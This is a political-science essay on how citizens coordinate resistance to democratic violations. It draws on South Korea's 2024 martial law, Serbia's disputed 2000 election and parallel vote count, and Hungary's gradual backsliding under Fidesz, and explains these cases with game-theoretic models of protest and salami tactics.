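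The government gave Cho a medal in September 2025, and the first special counsel to investigate that night declined to charge him. A second special counsel indicted him in August 2026 for playing an important part in the insurrection. Choi (2026), in *Hong Jang-won and Cho Sung-hyun Also Took Part in the Insurrection*, reports the prosecutors' claim that Cho told the men at the bridge to go in and pull people out, and kept sending troops into the grounds after the vote. His lawyers say he first thought the call-out was a counter-terrorism drill and that he was deliberately passive. Park (2026), in *Cho Sung-hyun's First Trial*, reports that the judges criticised the prosecutors when the trial opened in November 2026 for displaying statements the defence had not accepted as evidence. The second special counsel also indicted Hong Jang-won, a deputy intelligence chief who had testified that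 he refused to help arrest politicians.

Officers elsewhere also stalled that night. Counterintelligence troops on their way to the National Election Commission questioned their orders, pulled into rest stops and ate noodles at a convenience store. Much of this account comes from an opposition lawmaker's press release, which The Korea Times (2024) reported. Won adds that the counterintelligence command's legal director and all six of her colleagues objected to seizing the commission's servers, and that an army corps sent no troops after its own legal director called the order illegal. These delays and objections did not affect the vote, but they suggest that martial law would have met resistance within the army if it had lasted until morning.

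Nearly everyone who has said he hesitated had something to gain by saying so, as the Soviet generals did in 1991. The Asia Business Daily's *Generals Involved in Martial Law Whose Testimonies Contradict Each Other* gives examples of how widely the accounts differ. The strongest evidence of hesitation is how the soldiers behaved. About 300 armed soldiers got into the building, but none fired at anyone, and furniture and fire extinguishers kept them out of the chamber. Troops determined to clear it could surely have done so.

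The crowd helped lawmakers over the fence and also caused some of the soldiers' reluctance. *Special prosecutor indicts ex-Capital Defense Command brigade chief* (Yu, 2026) reports that investigators interpreted Cho's order at the bridge as an attempt to prevent casualties among the civilians around the Assembly. Karpukhin had made much the same calculation outside the White House in Moscow. Adding up the crowd's and the soldiers' contributions as if they were separate would therefore be misleading.

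### Two years in court

Agreement about the violation was widest on the night itself, when the leaders of all the main parties condemned the declaration. Four days later Yoon's party boycotted a vote to impeach him, and the motion failed because only 195 members took part and it needed 200 votes. A second attempt, on 14 December, passed with 204. The Constitutional Court removed him from office on 4 April 2025 by eight votes to none, and Lee Jae Myung won the election that followed. By early December 2026 the main criminal cases against Yoon stood as follows:

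| Charge | Sentence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Leading an insurrection | Life in prison (February 2026) | Appeal ruling due on 26 January 2027 |
| Sending drones into North Korea to create a pretext | 23 years, cut from 30 | Appeal ruling on 4 December 2026 |
| Bypassing cabinet members, falsifying the proclamation, resisting arrest | 7 years | Final since July 2026 |

Prosecutors have asked the appeal court for the death penalty in the insurrection case (EconoTimes, *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal*, 2026). The case that led to the seven-year sentence was the first of Yoon's to reach the Supreme Court (Kim Tong-hyung, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, Associated Press, 2026). Kim Yong-hyun received 30 years for the insurrection and, after appeal, 23 years in the drone case.

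Yoon's defenders have a case that is partly based on fact. The opposition had filed 22 impeachment motions against his officials and prosecutors, and a budget committee had voted only for cuts for the first time. His defenders also alleged fraud in the April 2024 parliamentary election, but the authorities found no evidence of it. Yoon said he had meant the declaration to warn the public about a legislature out of control, and his lawyers argued that such a brief episode had done no harm.

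The judges agreed that the opposition had obstructed Yoon and should have sought compromise, but they found no emergency close to the legal standard of war or a comparable crisis. He could have vetoed bills or gone to court, and a warning does not require soldiers at the Assembly. *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading* (Hong, 2025), an essay by a Korean judge, stresses the court's finding that the law contains no such thing as "warning" martial law. Some of Yoon's supporters stood by him. In January 2025 four senior lawmakers from his party joined a human wall outside his residence to block his arrest, according to the special counsel who later charged them. But they were arguing about whether martial law was justified, since nobody could deny that he had declared it.

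### Bad planning and a pretext that failed

The plan was poor. Yoon had the police close the gates but didn't press for lawmakers to be removed until after 00:30, when many were already inside. Soldiers had heard only that something serious was happening with North Korea, and they learned of martial law from the news. Phones and broadcasts kept working, and fire officials did not act on a request to help cut off power and water to media critical of Yoon. After the vote, when defence minister Kim told Yoon he had sent about 500 troops to the Assembly, Yoon complained that it should have been 1,000. Lawmakers were also lucky that it was a Tuesday in the middle of a budget dispute, so most of them were probably in Seoul.

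Some of this incompetence was hard to avoid. When Yoon raised martial law at a dinner in March 2024, his defence minister and intelligence chief both objected. He later replaced the minister with Kim and kept the planning to a small circle. Each additional officer he briefed increased the chance that someone would refuse or tell others. But a leader who hides his plans from officials he cannot trust takes them by surprise, which makes them act slowly and ask questions.

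The drone case shows a more worrying way the night could have gone. According to the charges, Yoon ordered covert drone flights over Pyongyang in about October 2024 to provoke North Korea into a military response. The Seoul High Court called the plan highly reprehensible, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). Had North Korea fired back, Yoon could have declared martial law during what looked like a real emergency. The television address, the legal status and Article 77 would have been the same, but some lawmakers might have hesitated to vote against the government during an attack, and soldiers would have had a plausible reason for their orders. A tripwire tied to an emergency power is therefore weakest when there is, or seems to be, an emergency.

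In July 2025 the Assembly changed the law to bar soldiers and police from entering its building without the Speaker's approval or obstructing its members. Officers now have a clearer reason to refuse such orders, but the law still relies on them to refuse. Yoon's opponents could recognise the violation, gather and vote without the army's consent. But they needed people in uniform, rather than machines, to question an unexplained flight, refrain from force at the chamber doors, and leave after the vote even though the president wanted them to stay.

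## Serbia 2000: a stolen election as the signal

Yoon declared martial law on television, so nobody could deny that he had done it. Slobodan Milošević, by contrast, claimed to be obeying the election law. He was president of Yugoslavia, which by 2000 consisted only of Serbia and the much smaller Montenegro. He lost the presidential election on 24 September 2000, but his officials published figures that left the winner just short of the majority he needed. To resist together, Serbs had to know that the figures were false and that other people knew it too. Independent counts showed this within days, and Milošević resigned on 6 October.

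### A result 90,000 votes short

According to *Whither the Bulldozer* (Cevallos, 2001), a United States Institute of Peace report, Milošević called the election himself, confident that he had neutralised his opponents. Most of the opposition united behind Vojislav Koštunica, a party leader little known outside politics. Before the vote, the International Crisis Group, which researches conflicts, found that very few Serbs expected Milošević to leave if he lost. Some voters preferred Koštunica but feared his victory would bring a violent crackdown.

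A candidate needed more than half the votes to win without a second round. *Serbia After Elections* (2000), a report by AIM, a network of independent Balkan journalists, describes how the government's account changed. Milošević's side first claimed he led by 56 per cent to 33, and a day later by 44 to 41. The Federal Election Commission, which had expelled its opposition members, then put Koštunica first with 48.22 per cent against 40.23 and ordered a second round for 8 October. With 5.04 million votes cast, Koštunica was about 90,000 votes short of a majority.

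AIM's correspondent interpreted this as an offer. The government had admitted losing the local elections and was inviting the opposition into a runoff that Koštunica would enter as the favourite. A theft that still leaves the opposition a runoff is harder to resist than a plain claim of victory, because some of the victims may prefer the runoff to a fight. Koštunica refused. AIM's *Post-Election Serbia* (2000) quotes his open letter to Milošević, which said that taking part would make Koštunica an accomplice in the theft.

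### Counting from outside the polling stations

The best-known independent count came from the Center for Free Elections and Democracy (CeSID). Four law students and a sociology professor had founded it in 1997, after three months of protest over fraud in local elections. Cosic (2025), its deputy director in 2000, recalls in *Serbia* that its campaign slogan was "one plus one equals two". The authorities refused to accredit its observers. Less than three weeks before the vote, police raided its offices, took the equipment and detained staff. CeSID had expected this, so its main office was partly a decoy, and the work continued from backup offices.

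On election day about 6,000 volunteers stood outside some 5,000 of Serbia's 10,673 polling stations. The law required each station's board to post its result at the entrance after counting. In earlier elections the cheating had happened later, when district commissions added up the local results. The volunteers therefore copied the posted figures, sent them in by telephone and email, and collected written forms as proof. Officials could still have stuffed ballot boxes before the local count, but that would presumably have helped Milošević, so the posted results would have understated Koštunica's lead.

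Several parties kept their own tallies. The next table combines figures from Pritchard (2000), in *News from Serbia*, with an early count by the far-right Radical Party, reported in OHR's *RTRS News Summary, 25 September 2000* (2000).

| Who counted | Koštunica (%) | Milošević (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Election Commission | 48.22 | 40.23 |
| Opposition coalition | 52.54 | 35.01 |
| Radical Party, partial count | 54.57 | 36.20 |
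| CeSID, from 3,575 polling stations | 56.87 | 33.59 |

The independent counts differ by more than four points, partly because each covered different polling stations. In many disputes, a gap like that would have left people arguing over whose figures to believe. It didn't matter here because all three counts put Koštunica above half, the only threshold at issue. When CeSID gave Milošević every vote that nobody could check, Koštunica still had 54.2 per cent. Other mathematicians made every doubtful assumption in Milošević's favour and still put Koštunica at 50.7 per cent. One of them said that Milošević could force a second round only by forging all 600,000 ballots printed in Albanian, which were meant mostly for Kosovo Albanians who were boycotting the vote.

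Serbians had suspected fraud before, but the count added a figure that anyone could check by comparing the sheet on the local school door with the published total. Everyone could also see that the commission refused when the opposition asked it to compare its records with the opposition's copies. CeSID could not use state television, so it spread its results on billboards, posters and flyers, which people read in the street alongside their neighbours.

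Cosic calls CeSID the only source on the election that people trusted, but he co-founded it and is not neutral. Better evidence comes from groups that had no wish to help Koštunica. By 28 September, Milošević's coalition partners, the Radicals, had recognised Koštunica as president, as had the Serbian Orthodox Church and an opposition party that had run its own candidate. The miners' strike had not yet begun, so these groups were not simply giving in to popular pressure.

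### A strike, a deadline and 5 October

On 29 September some 7,000 miners stopped work at Kolubara, whose coal was essential to Serbia's electricity supply. The army's chief of staff arrived with armoured vehicles but failed to persuade them to return to work. A Belgrade judge refused to order the strike leaders' arrest. On 4 October hundreds of police moved in, and the miners telephoned nearby towns for help. About 10,000 people came, according to AIM, and the police ignored orders to disperse them. By the next day more than a hundred large companies were on strike.

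The opposition then gave Milošević until three o'clock on Thursday 5 October to accept defeat, and called on people to gather outside the federal parliament in Belgrade. Those who already agreed that he had stolen the election now knew where to be and when. On the morning of the 5th, state radio announced that the Constitutional Court had annulled the vote and ordered a new one only at the end of his term, the following summer. *A day of reckoning* (Crawshaw and Peric Zimonjic, 2000) describes cars and buses streaming towards the capital by then.

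*Power and persuasion* (Binnendijk and Marovic, 2006) cites a magazine estimate that the crowd reached about 800,000. Police fired tear gas shortly before three. Within about an hour demonstrators were inside parliament, and others soon drove a bulldozer into the state television building. By evening the state news agency had changed sides. One young woman died, and accounts differ on how.

The police gave way partly because some commanders had decided beforehand not to obey orders. Binnendijk and Marovic report that the government immediately fired commanders who said openly that they would not act against protesters. On the night before the rally, others privately told the opposition leader Zoran Đinđić that they would receive orders but not carry them out. He said afterwards that he had not fully believed them. Marovic, a leader of the youth movement Otpor, spent 5 October as an army conscript.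 His officers disappeared during the day, and that evening the soldiers debated whether to join the protest with or without their weapons.

The day was less spontaneous than it looked, and not entirely peaceful. Cevallos writes that the opposition had planned the takeover of parliament and some of the media in detail, and that the mayor of Čačak brought a force of 1,000 armed men. The rigged count was also only one of many causes. Serbia had been through four wars and years of sanctions. Otpor claimed more than 70,000 activists, and the United States had spent about $25 million supporting democratic groups. Milošević had survived the exposure of fraud in 1996 by giving the opposition the town halls it had won.

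*Stolen Elections* (Thompson and Kuntz 2004) argues that stolen elections deserve attention as triggers in their own right. A stolen election angers people, shows how many of them oppose the ruler, raises their expectation of winning, and tests whether officials will stay loyal. Few other abuses do all of this at once, and neither a march nor a newspaper ban produces a count of each side's supporters.

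### Why bad government alone coordinates people poorly

In *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, Fearon (2006) asks why a ruler who could use force would hold an election and obey the result. In his model, a ruler has a fixed sum each year, distributes as much as she chooses among many citizens, and keeps the rest. Any citizen can protest at some loss to themselves, and the ruler falls if enough do.

If citizens can all see what each of them receives, they can enforce an agreed division by all protesting when the ruler cheats any one of them, as in Weingast's bargain between two groups. Even then, they might never protest, and the ruler would keep everything.

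Now suppose that citizens see only their own share. A pensioner whose payment does not arrive cannot tell whether the ruler has robbed thousands or a clerk has lost her file. Even if everyone has a grievance, she cannot tell from her own what the others will do. If she protests alone, her neighbours may not hear of it. Fearon proves that when a protest must reach some minimum size before others notice it, the only peaceful outcome is one in which the citizens get nothing.

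A fixed election calendar avoids this problem. All citizens can see whether the polls open on the appointed day, and they know that the others can see it too. The votes then combine what each person privately knows about the government. Citizens can therefore agree to rebel if the ruler cancels the election, rigs it blatantly or refuses to leave after losing. A ruler who expects this will hold the election and accept the result, so nobody has to rebel.

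Elections also reduce false alarms. In another version of the model, citizens notice only whether times are good or bad, and bad luck alone can make times bad. Without elections, they can deter the ruler from misconduct only by rebelling whenever times are bad, even if she has done nothing wrong. If bad luck comes one year in five and a rebellion does 10 units of harm, these mistaken rebellions do an average of 2 units of harm a year. With elections, citizens can vote her out in bad times and rebel only if she refuses to leave.

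Milošević held the election on the appointed day and did not claim to have won, so he avoided the two violations that the electoral calendar guards against most clearly. Fearon calls subtle fraud the potential Achilles heel of his solution, because citizens who form different impressions of the true result must again guess what others will do. In Serbia, the independent counts made the fraud clear.

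### Regimes that survive although everyone could topple them

Even tiny differences in people's impressions can stop them from acting. The standard model of this is a global game, a coordination game in which people receive slightly different information about the same situation. In the strike example, citizens join if they see at least a 0.4 chance of success. The regime's strength, θ, is the share of citizens needed to topple it, so a regime with a θ of 0.7 falls if 70 per cent of them act. A regime with a θ below 0 collapses unaided, and no one can remove one with a θ above 1.

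No one knows θ exactly. Each person has a private impression of it, from talk in a queue or the tone of a policeman, that equals θ plus a small random error. Suppose that people join if their impression is below some cutoff k, and stay home otherwise. Write σ for the typical size of the errors (their standard deviation) and Φ for the cumulative normal distribution. The share of people who join is then Φ((k − θ)/σ). The strongest regime that falls, with strength θ*, is the one for which this share is just enough:

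Φ((k − θ*)/σ) = θ*.

The cutoff k has to be the impression at which a person is undecided. If people have no other information about the regime, someone with exactly that impression puts the chance that it will fall at

Φ((θ* − k)/σ) = 1 − θ*.

This person is undecided when the chance is 0.4, so θ* = 0.6. Regimes with strength below 0.6 fall and those above it survive, however small the errors are.

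Someone whose impression is 0.95 may be sure that everyone together could win. But winning would take almost everyone, and people with slightly higher impressions will probably stay home, so this person does too. Someone at 0.9 can work that out and also stays home. The same reasoning keeps people with lower impressions at home, down to about 0.6, where winning takes few enough people that they will risk joining.

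Turnout drops abruptly once a regime is strong enough. When people's estimates of its strength are off by about 0.05, 99 per cent of the population protests against a regime that half could topple, but only 4 per cent protests if toppling it would take 70 per cent. Those who stay home in the second case may hate the regime just as much, and nearly all of them have good information about how strong it is. Repression lets weaker regimes survive. Doubling the penalty for a failed protest raises the chance of success people require before joining from 0.4 to 0.57, which here lowers the cutoff for survival from 0.6 to 0.43.

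### What a public signal changes

Now add an estimate of θ that everybody sees, such as an election result. Call the estimate y and its typical error τ. People combine it with their private impressions, and the two conditions above become one equation:

(θ* − y)/τ² − Φ⁻¹(θ*)/σ = a constant.

As θ* rises, the first term rises and the second pulls the total down. If the second always dominates, there is one solution and so one possible outcome. The slope of Φ⁻¹ is never less than √(2π), or about 2.5, so several solutions become possible for some values of y when

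τ² < σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ.

If people's private information has an error of 0.05, the public signal needs an error below about 0.14 to change the outcome. It can be much less accurate than the private information because people use it to predict what others will do.

Suppose a public signal indicates that the regime's strength is 0.6, with an error of 0.10. In one stable outcome, people turn out readily and any regime weaker than about 0.99 falls, and in the other, they stay home and almost no regime falls. Such a signal makes it possible to topple regimes with strengths between 0.6 and 1, but it does not ensure that anyone will try. If the signal indicates a strength above about 0.70, the only stable outcome is that people stay home, so people can also learn from a signal that resistance is hopeless.

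*Elections, Protest, and Alternation of Power* (Little, Tucker and LaGatta, 2013) argues that the 50 per cent rule can lead citizens to act together when they might otherwise acquiesce. In its model, an election result is only a public and imperfect measure of the ruler's popularity. If it is precise enough, citizens could coordinate on either protest or acquiescence after a close result, and the legal threshold becomes the focal point that decides between them. They protest if a ruler with less than half the vote stays, and a ruler who expects this leaves at once.

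If the election result is too noisy, the threshold loses this power. A ruler may still fall after a bad result, but the vote share at which that happens depends on such things as how difficult or dangerous it is to protest, and is not tied to 50 per cent. The ruler also has reason to wait and see how many people protest. Little and colleagues put Milošević in this category. That seems right for the official figures, and it explains why a second count was worth so much effort. When they extend their model to fraud, a public report of heavy cheating brings more people into the streets, and citizens may need accurate monitoring to enforce the rule at all.

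An earlier version of the paper adds that citizens must not be too polarised. Little and colleagues assume that people get some satisfaction from protesting against a ruler they dislike and some discomfort from protesting against one they like. If these feelings are very strong, people act on them regardless of what others do, so a shared threshold does less to coordinate them.

The ruler's supporters see the public signal too. In Serbia the same count reached the crowds, the Radicals and the police. Tyson and Smith, in *Dual-Layered Coordination and Political Instability*, model opponents deciding whether to rebel and supporters deciding whether to desert. In their model, even well-informed supporters respond strongly to public news, because they know it will influence the less informed. A government therefore can't reassure its own side simply by telling it privately that all is well.

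The date of an uprising remains unpredictable. *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) models people who can attack a regime repeatedly and learn from its survival. Several outcomes can then be possible even when a single round would allow only one. The regime's underlying strength may predict whether it eventually falls, but not when or after how many attempts. Quiet periods can give way to periods in which a large attack is possible, even if that strength does not change.

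### Observers as certifiers

CeSID acted as a certifier, a trusted body that states publicly whether someone has crossed a line. Foreign observers could not do this job in Serbia. The government refused visas to the election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE/ODIHR) and told it that it had no right to comment. OSCE/ODIHR's *Elections in the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia* (2000) still called the elections "fundamentally flawed" the day after the vote, using reports from other sources. That judgement was justified, but it did not show who had won, since the right candidate can win even a badly flawed election. The parallel count established that Koštunica had won outright.

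Fearon thinks monitors can deter fraud if they agree on whether it was blatant, but warns that as monitoring groups multiply, they often send confused signals. He cites work by the political scientist Susan Hyde on Armenia's 2003 presidential election, where observers visited polling stations almost at random. In the first round, the incumbent's vote was almost 6 per cent lower on average at the stations they visited. This is good evidence that observers reduce cheating where they are present, but it does not show whether their reports help citizens to act.

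In *Information and Self-Enforcing Democracy* (2014), Hyde and Nikolay Marinov compared national elections across many countries and found more protest after those that international observers had reported on negatively. The result fits the theory, but observers tend to condemn the worst elections, which would probably provoke more protest anyway, so the comparison cannot fully separate the effect of the report from the effect of the fraud.

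A certifier may also give a ruler a reason to hold fair elections. The published version of *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon 2011) shows that when organisations can observe and announce how discontented people are, a ruler may prefer committing to fair elections over governing without them and facing a damaging rebellion every so often. Milošević chose to govern without fair elections and tried to silence the organisation.

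### How many people are enough

Nobody can observe the number θ in the global game, but activists have long wanted to know its value. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan came closest to an empirical answer in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). They compared 323 violent and non-violent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to remove a government, end an occupation or win independence for a territory. About 53 per cent of the non-violent campaigns succeeded, against 26 per cent of the violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan attribute much of the gap to participation, since non-violent campaigns were on average about four times as large.

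Chenoweth later noticed that no campaign in the data had failed if at least 3.5 per cent of the population took part at its peak. The figure became famous after a talk in 2013, and many activists treated it as a target. In a 2020 paper Chenoweth identified two exceptions, Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain from 2011. The movement in Bahrain failed although more than 6 per cent of the population had taken part. Chenoweth also stressed that most successful non-violent campaigns never reached 3.5 per cent, and that the figure is a rule of thumb drawn from past campaigns.

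Few movements get 3.5 per cent of the population into the streets, and those that do usually have much wider support, often including friends and relatives of the police. A movement that reached 3.5 per cent through excellent organisation alone might lack that support. Crowd size also depends partly on whether people expect the movement to succeed, so it can't be treated as a separate cause of success.

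Serbia easily passed the 3.5 per cent mark. Outside Kosovo it had about 7.5 million people, so the mark was some 260,000, and the crowd on 5 October was about three times that. But AIM reported that 300,000 or more people had gathered across the country each day in the week before, and Milošević was still in office. On 5 October the crowd was larger and in one place, it had a deadline, and police commanders had decided overnight not to stop it.

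## Hungary since 2010: erosion in steps too small to trigger resistance

In Serbia, a false election result gave people a specific wrong to resist and a reason to act immediately. Opponents of Viktor Orbán in Hungary had no event that clear. His party, Fidesz, won the election of April 2010 and governed until it lost the election of April 2026. During that time, Hungary became what many observers call an electoral autocracy. *Observation of the parliamentary elections in Hungary* (Hispán, 2026), a report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, uses the term for a system in which voters can still change the government but the ruling party has entrenched large advantages for itself. This is an example of democratic backsliding, in which the people who run a government gradually weaken the checks on it. Hungary's parliament did this one step at a time, and most of the steps were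 lawful in form.

### What Fidesz changed, and why it said it did

Fidesz came to power after a financial crisis and years of anger at a Socialist-led government, as the BTI (2026) country report recounts. Fidesz and its small Christian Democratic ally won about 53 per cent of the vote, which gave them more than two thirds of the seats, enough to amend the constitution on their own.

An early clash shows how hard it was to object. In the summer of 2010 parliament put a 98 per cent tax on large severance payments to public employees and backdated it. When the Constitutional Court struck the tax down, parliament took away the court's power to review most budget and tax laws. Anyone who wanted to defend the court first had to defend large payouts to departing officials, for whom few voters felt sorry.

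| Date | Step | Official reason | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2010 | Limits on the Constitutional Court's review of budget and tax laws | Repairing public finances in a crisis | Protests from lawyers and the opposition |
| December 2010 | New media law, with a regulator chosen by Fidesz | Replacing outdated rules, protecting children and human dignity | Blank front pages, a march by thousands, criticism from the EU |
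| April 2011 | New constitution | Replacing a text first adopted under Communism in 1949 | Opposition boycott, and a protest by tens of thousands when it took effect |
| 2011 | Judges' retirement age cut from 70 to 62 | One retirement rule for the public sector | EU court ruled it unlawful in 2012 |
| December 2011 | New electoral law and districts | A smaller, cheaper parliament and fairer districts | Opposition lawmakers chained themselves to parliament's entrances |
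| March 2020 | Rule by decree with no end date | The pandemic | Criticism mainly from abroad, while Hungary restricted gatherings |
| May 2022 | New state of danger, again with rule by decree | The war in Ukraine | Little protest |

Fidesz also made its changes hard to undo. It expanded the list of "cardinal laws", which only a two-thirds majority can change, to cover matters such as public finances and state assets. *Magyar's first 100 days in office* (2026), a study by the Warsaw research institute OSW, describes a Budget Council full of Fidesz appointees that could refuse to approve a budget, which could lead to the dissolution of parliament. A later government with an ordinary majority would have had to govern within these constraints.

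The steps continued until the year before the 2026 election. In 2023 parliament set up a Sovereignty Protection Office, officially to guard against foreign interference. The office later stigmatised opposition figures and independent media. In 2024 parliament redrew more than a third of the constituencies. In 2025 it abolished limits on campaign spending and passed a law that the police used to ban the Budapest Pride march. The state of danger declared in 2022 was still in force on election day.

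### Why no step became the moment to resist

Hungarians did protest, but different people protested against different steps. The retirement rule hurt judges, the media law hurt journalists, and the electoral law hurt small parties. Each time, everyone else was in much the same position as the spared group in Weingast's game.

Each measure also had a justification that a fair-minded person might accept. The old constitution dated from 1949, and the Constitutional Court had objected to the unequal size of the old electoral districts. A citizen who thought a measure sinister could expect a neighbour to think it merely clumsy. South Koreans in December 2024, by contrast, could be sure that their neighbours recognised martial law.

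The government sometimes made concessions. It softened parts of the media law after the European Commission complained, and it gave up the open-ended pandemic powers within three months, though it soon had new ones. After the ruling on judges, it raised their retirement age again, but other people already held most of the senior posts. These concessions suggested that ordinary complaints and lawsuits were working, which made stronger action look unnecessary.

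Protesters did defeat the government over a tax on internet use, charged by the gigabyte, which it announced in October 2014. Tens of thousands marched in Budapest twice within a few days, and Orbán dropped the plan by the end of the month. The tax mattered far less to Hungarian democracy than the electoral law did, but every household with a connection expected to pay it and knew that the others did too.

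### The arithmetic of salami tactics

This method of reaching a forbidden goal by steps each too small to provoke a response is called "salami tactics." Historians usually credit the term to Mátyás Rákosi, the Hungarian Communist leader who eliminated his rivals slice by slice in the late 1940s.

Suppose each step harms a citizen by d and resisting harms them by c. Assume for simplicity that resistance always works. A citizen who considers each step separately resists only if d is greater than c. If d is 1 and c is 4, the citizen never resists. After ten steps they have lost 10, although they would have lost only 4 by stopping the first.

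A citizen who looked ahead would resist at once, if it were clear that ten steps were coming. But no ruler announces them. Let q be the citizen's estimate of the chance that each step will lead to another. The expected loss from the present step and all later ones is

d(1 + q + q² + …) = d/(1 − q).

If resisting now would prevent all of it, resistance is worthwhile when q is above 1 − d/c, which here is 0.75. A ruler can therefore take the first step safely if people think there is at least a one in four chance that it will be the last. A plausible official reason for the step helps keep q low.

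People learn as the steps accumulate, so q rises. But the cost of resistance may rise too, as courts, newspapers and other potential allies lose their independence. In the next table, citizens raise q after every step, and the last column shows the cost of resistance if each step adds 1 to it.

| Step | q | Expected loss from here on | Constant cost | Rising cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
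| 2 | 2/3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 5/6 | 6 | 4 | 8 |

Citizens resist at the fourth step if resisting stays equally hard, but if it gets harder they never resist, even though they see more and more clearly where the steps are leading. Orbán hardly hid where he was heading. According to an essay in the Journal of Democracy, he was speaking proudly of an "illiberal state" as early as 2014. By then his appointees ran most of the bodies that might have stopped him.

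Citizens also differ in how much they will tolerate, which the example leaves out. One person has had enough after the media law and another after the electoral law, and neither sees a crowd to join. Fearon wrote that elected rulers often undermine democracy in steps "too small to provide a clear signal that rebellion is called for". A line agreed in advance could help by giving citizens a shared limit. They would then respond because the line had been crossed, even if that step did them little harm.

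### When the other party can take revenge

A government may also hold back because it fears what its rivals will do when they take power. In *Democracy by Deterrence*, Helmke, Kroeger and Paine model two parties that can each bend electoral rules in their favour, for example by redrawing districts. The law limits how far each can go. If mutual restraint breaks down, both go as far as the law allows, so the legal limits determine how much each has to fear from the other.

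Suppose, using invented numbers, that two parties expect to govern equally often, and whichever governs can legally shift 5 seats to itself. If both do so, each gains 5 seats half the time and loses 5 the other half. Neither comes out ahead on average, so the threat of retaliation can restrain both. But if the law lets one party shift 15 seats and the other only 2, the first gains an average of 6.5 seats if both use this power, and the threat no longer deters it.

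Helmke and colleagues apply this to the United States, where the law does not mention parties but some groups of voters are easier to disadvantage. Urban voters are easy to pack into a few districts, and voter-identification laws tend to burden poorer and minority voters more. When those groups mostly support the Democrats, the same rules give Republicans more room to tilt elections and less reason to fear retaliation. The University of Rochester's *Why don’t all politicians resort to antidemocratic tactics to stay in power?* quotes Kroeger as saying that weaker links between race and party would make deterrence more effective.

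The model assumes that both parties obey an established constitution, so it fits Hungary only loosely. Fidesz could rewrite the constitutional bounds itself, and it used cardinal laws and long appointments to tilt them in its favor. Opponents who won an ordinary majority could have done little in return. To do the same to Fidesz, they would have needed two thirds of the seats, and for four elections nobody else came close.

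### Acts that may be legitimate but do not look it

Some political acts make later resistance harder without breaking any rule. Ingham (2025), in *Institutional Forbearance as a Mechanism of Democratic Stability*, argues that officials should usually refrain from legitimate acts whose legitimacy is not common knowledge. Perfect common knowledge is unrealistic for a whole country, so it is enough if almost everyone who hears of the act is confident that it is legitimate and that almost everyone else is confident of this too.

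Ingham's example is the US Senate's refusal in 2016 to hold hearings on Merrick Garland, President Obama's nominee to the Supreme Court. Suppose this broke no rule. Many Democrats still thought it did, and saw Republicans accept it. They could conclude that Republicans honestly read the rules differently, or that Republicans did not care about the rules. Republicans could wonder the same about the Democrats who objected. These "seeds of doubt", as Ingham calls them, give each side less reason to expect the other to help defend democracy against a real violation, so people who would resist only if others did become less willing to resist.

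On this account, a disputed act does damage even if it leads to nothing else, so a would-be autocrat has a reason to seek out such acts. This is plausible but so far mainly theoretical. Ingham suggests testing it with surveys that measure whether people lose confidence in their fellow citizens after watching them accept an abuse.

Restraint is risky too. If a politician has tried to subvert an election, a prosecutor who brings charges may convince half the country that the charges are partisan, but declining to bring them may encourage the next attempt. Ingham calls this the Democrat's Dilemma and offers no general solution.

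### Do citizens agree on where the lines are?

Weingast's bargain works only if citizens agree that a principle matters and that someone has violated it. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, has surveyed experts and the public on both questions. *Searching for Bright Lines in the Trump Presidency* (Carey, Helmke and colleagues) reports the surveys from February 2017 to July 2018, which covered 27 principles in most rounds.

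Donald Trump's supporters and opponents largely agreed on which principles matter. On 22 of the 27 principles, the shares of each group calling the principle important or essential differed by less than 10 percentage points. For constitutional limits on the executive, the shares were 81 and 84 per cent. But the two groups were 37 points apart on whether the United States was respecting those limits.

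The public also disagreed with the experts. In July 2018, 76 per cent of experts thought American elections were largely free of fraud, but only 44 per cent of the public did. Among experts, 97 per cent considered freedom of the press important or essential, compared with 73 per cent of the public. In every round, fewer than one in six invited experts replied, so their answers may not represent the profession. Still, much of the public might not react to a tripwire that experts find obvious.

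The most promising lines concerned misconduct. Trump's supporters and opponents gave similar answers about whether officials used their posts for private gain and whether politics compromised investigations of officials, and both groups were dissatisfied. Corruption may therefore be a better rallying point than the separation of powers, even when the separation of powers is in greater danger.

Experts have since become more alarmed. Bright Line Watch's experts rated American democracy at 67 on a scale from 0 to 100 after the November 2024 election, and at 55 in February 2025, a few weeks into Trump's second term. That was a large fall for so short a time, but people cannot use experts' alarm to coordinate resistance if half the public does not share it.

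Even people who see a violation may decide that something else matters more. In *Democracy in America?* (2020), the political scientists Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik asked Americans to choose between invented candidates who differed in party and policies. Some candidates also held an undemocratic position, such as ignoring unfavourable court rulings or closing polling stations in the other party's strongholds. These candidates lost about 11.7 per cent of their vote share, but only 3.5 per cent in contests where the candidates combined party and policy as they usually do in real elections. Only about 13 per cent of respondents were willing to punish an undemocratic candidate of their own party by voting for the other party's.

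Real voters may punish violations even less than the respondents did, because their votes have consequences and they hear excuses and denials instead of a plain statement of what each candidate has done. On the other hand, one sentence on a survey form cannot convey what it is like to live under a government that ignores the courts. The results suggest that most people will not abandon their party over a single violation, but leave open whether many violations, together with high prices and failing hospitals, would have more effect.

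### The election of April 2026

Hungarians voted Fidesz out of power on 12 April 2026. Political Capital's *Hungarian Citizen Election Report* (2026) reports that Tisza, a party led by Péter Magyar, won 53.2 per cent of the vote and 141 of the 199 seats, against 38.6 per cent and 52 seats for Fidesz and its ally, on a record turnout of 79.56 per cent. If an election can end sixteen years of erosion, Hungarians may never have needed a tripwire.

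Fidesz held its power lawfully and had won four elections in a row. An uprising against the media law or the new constitution would have opposed a government that had recently won a very large mandate. Végh (2026) concludes in *The Limits of Electoral Autocracy* that electoral autocracies can be more vulnerable than they appear when the opposition adapts, coordinates and is ready to exploit a loss of legitimacy.

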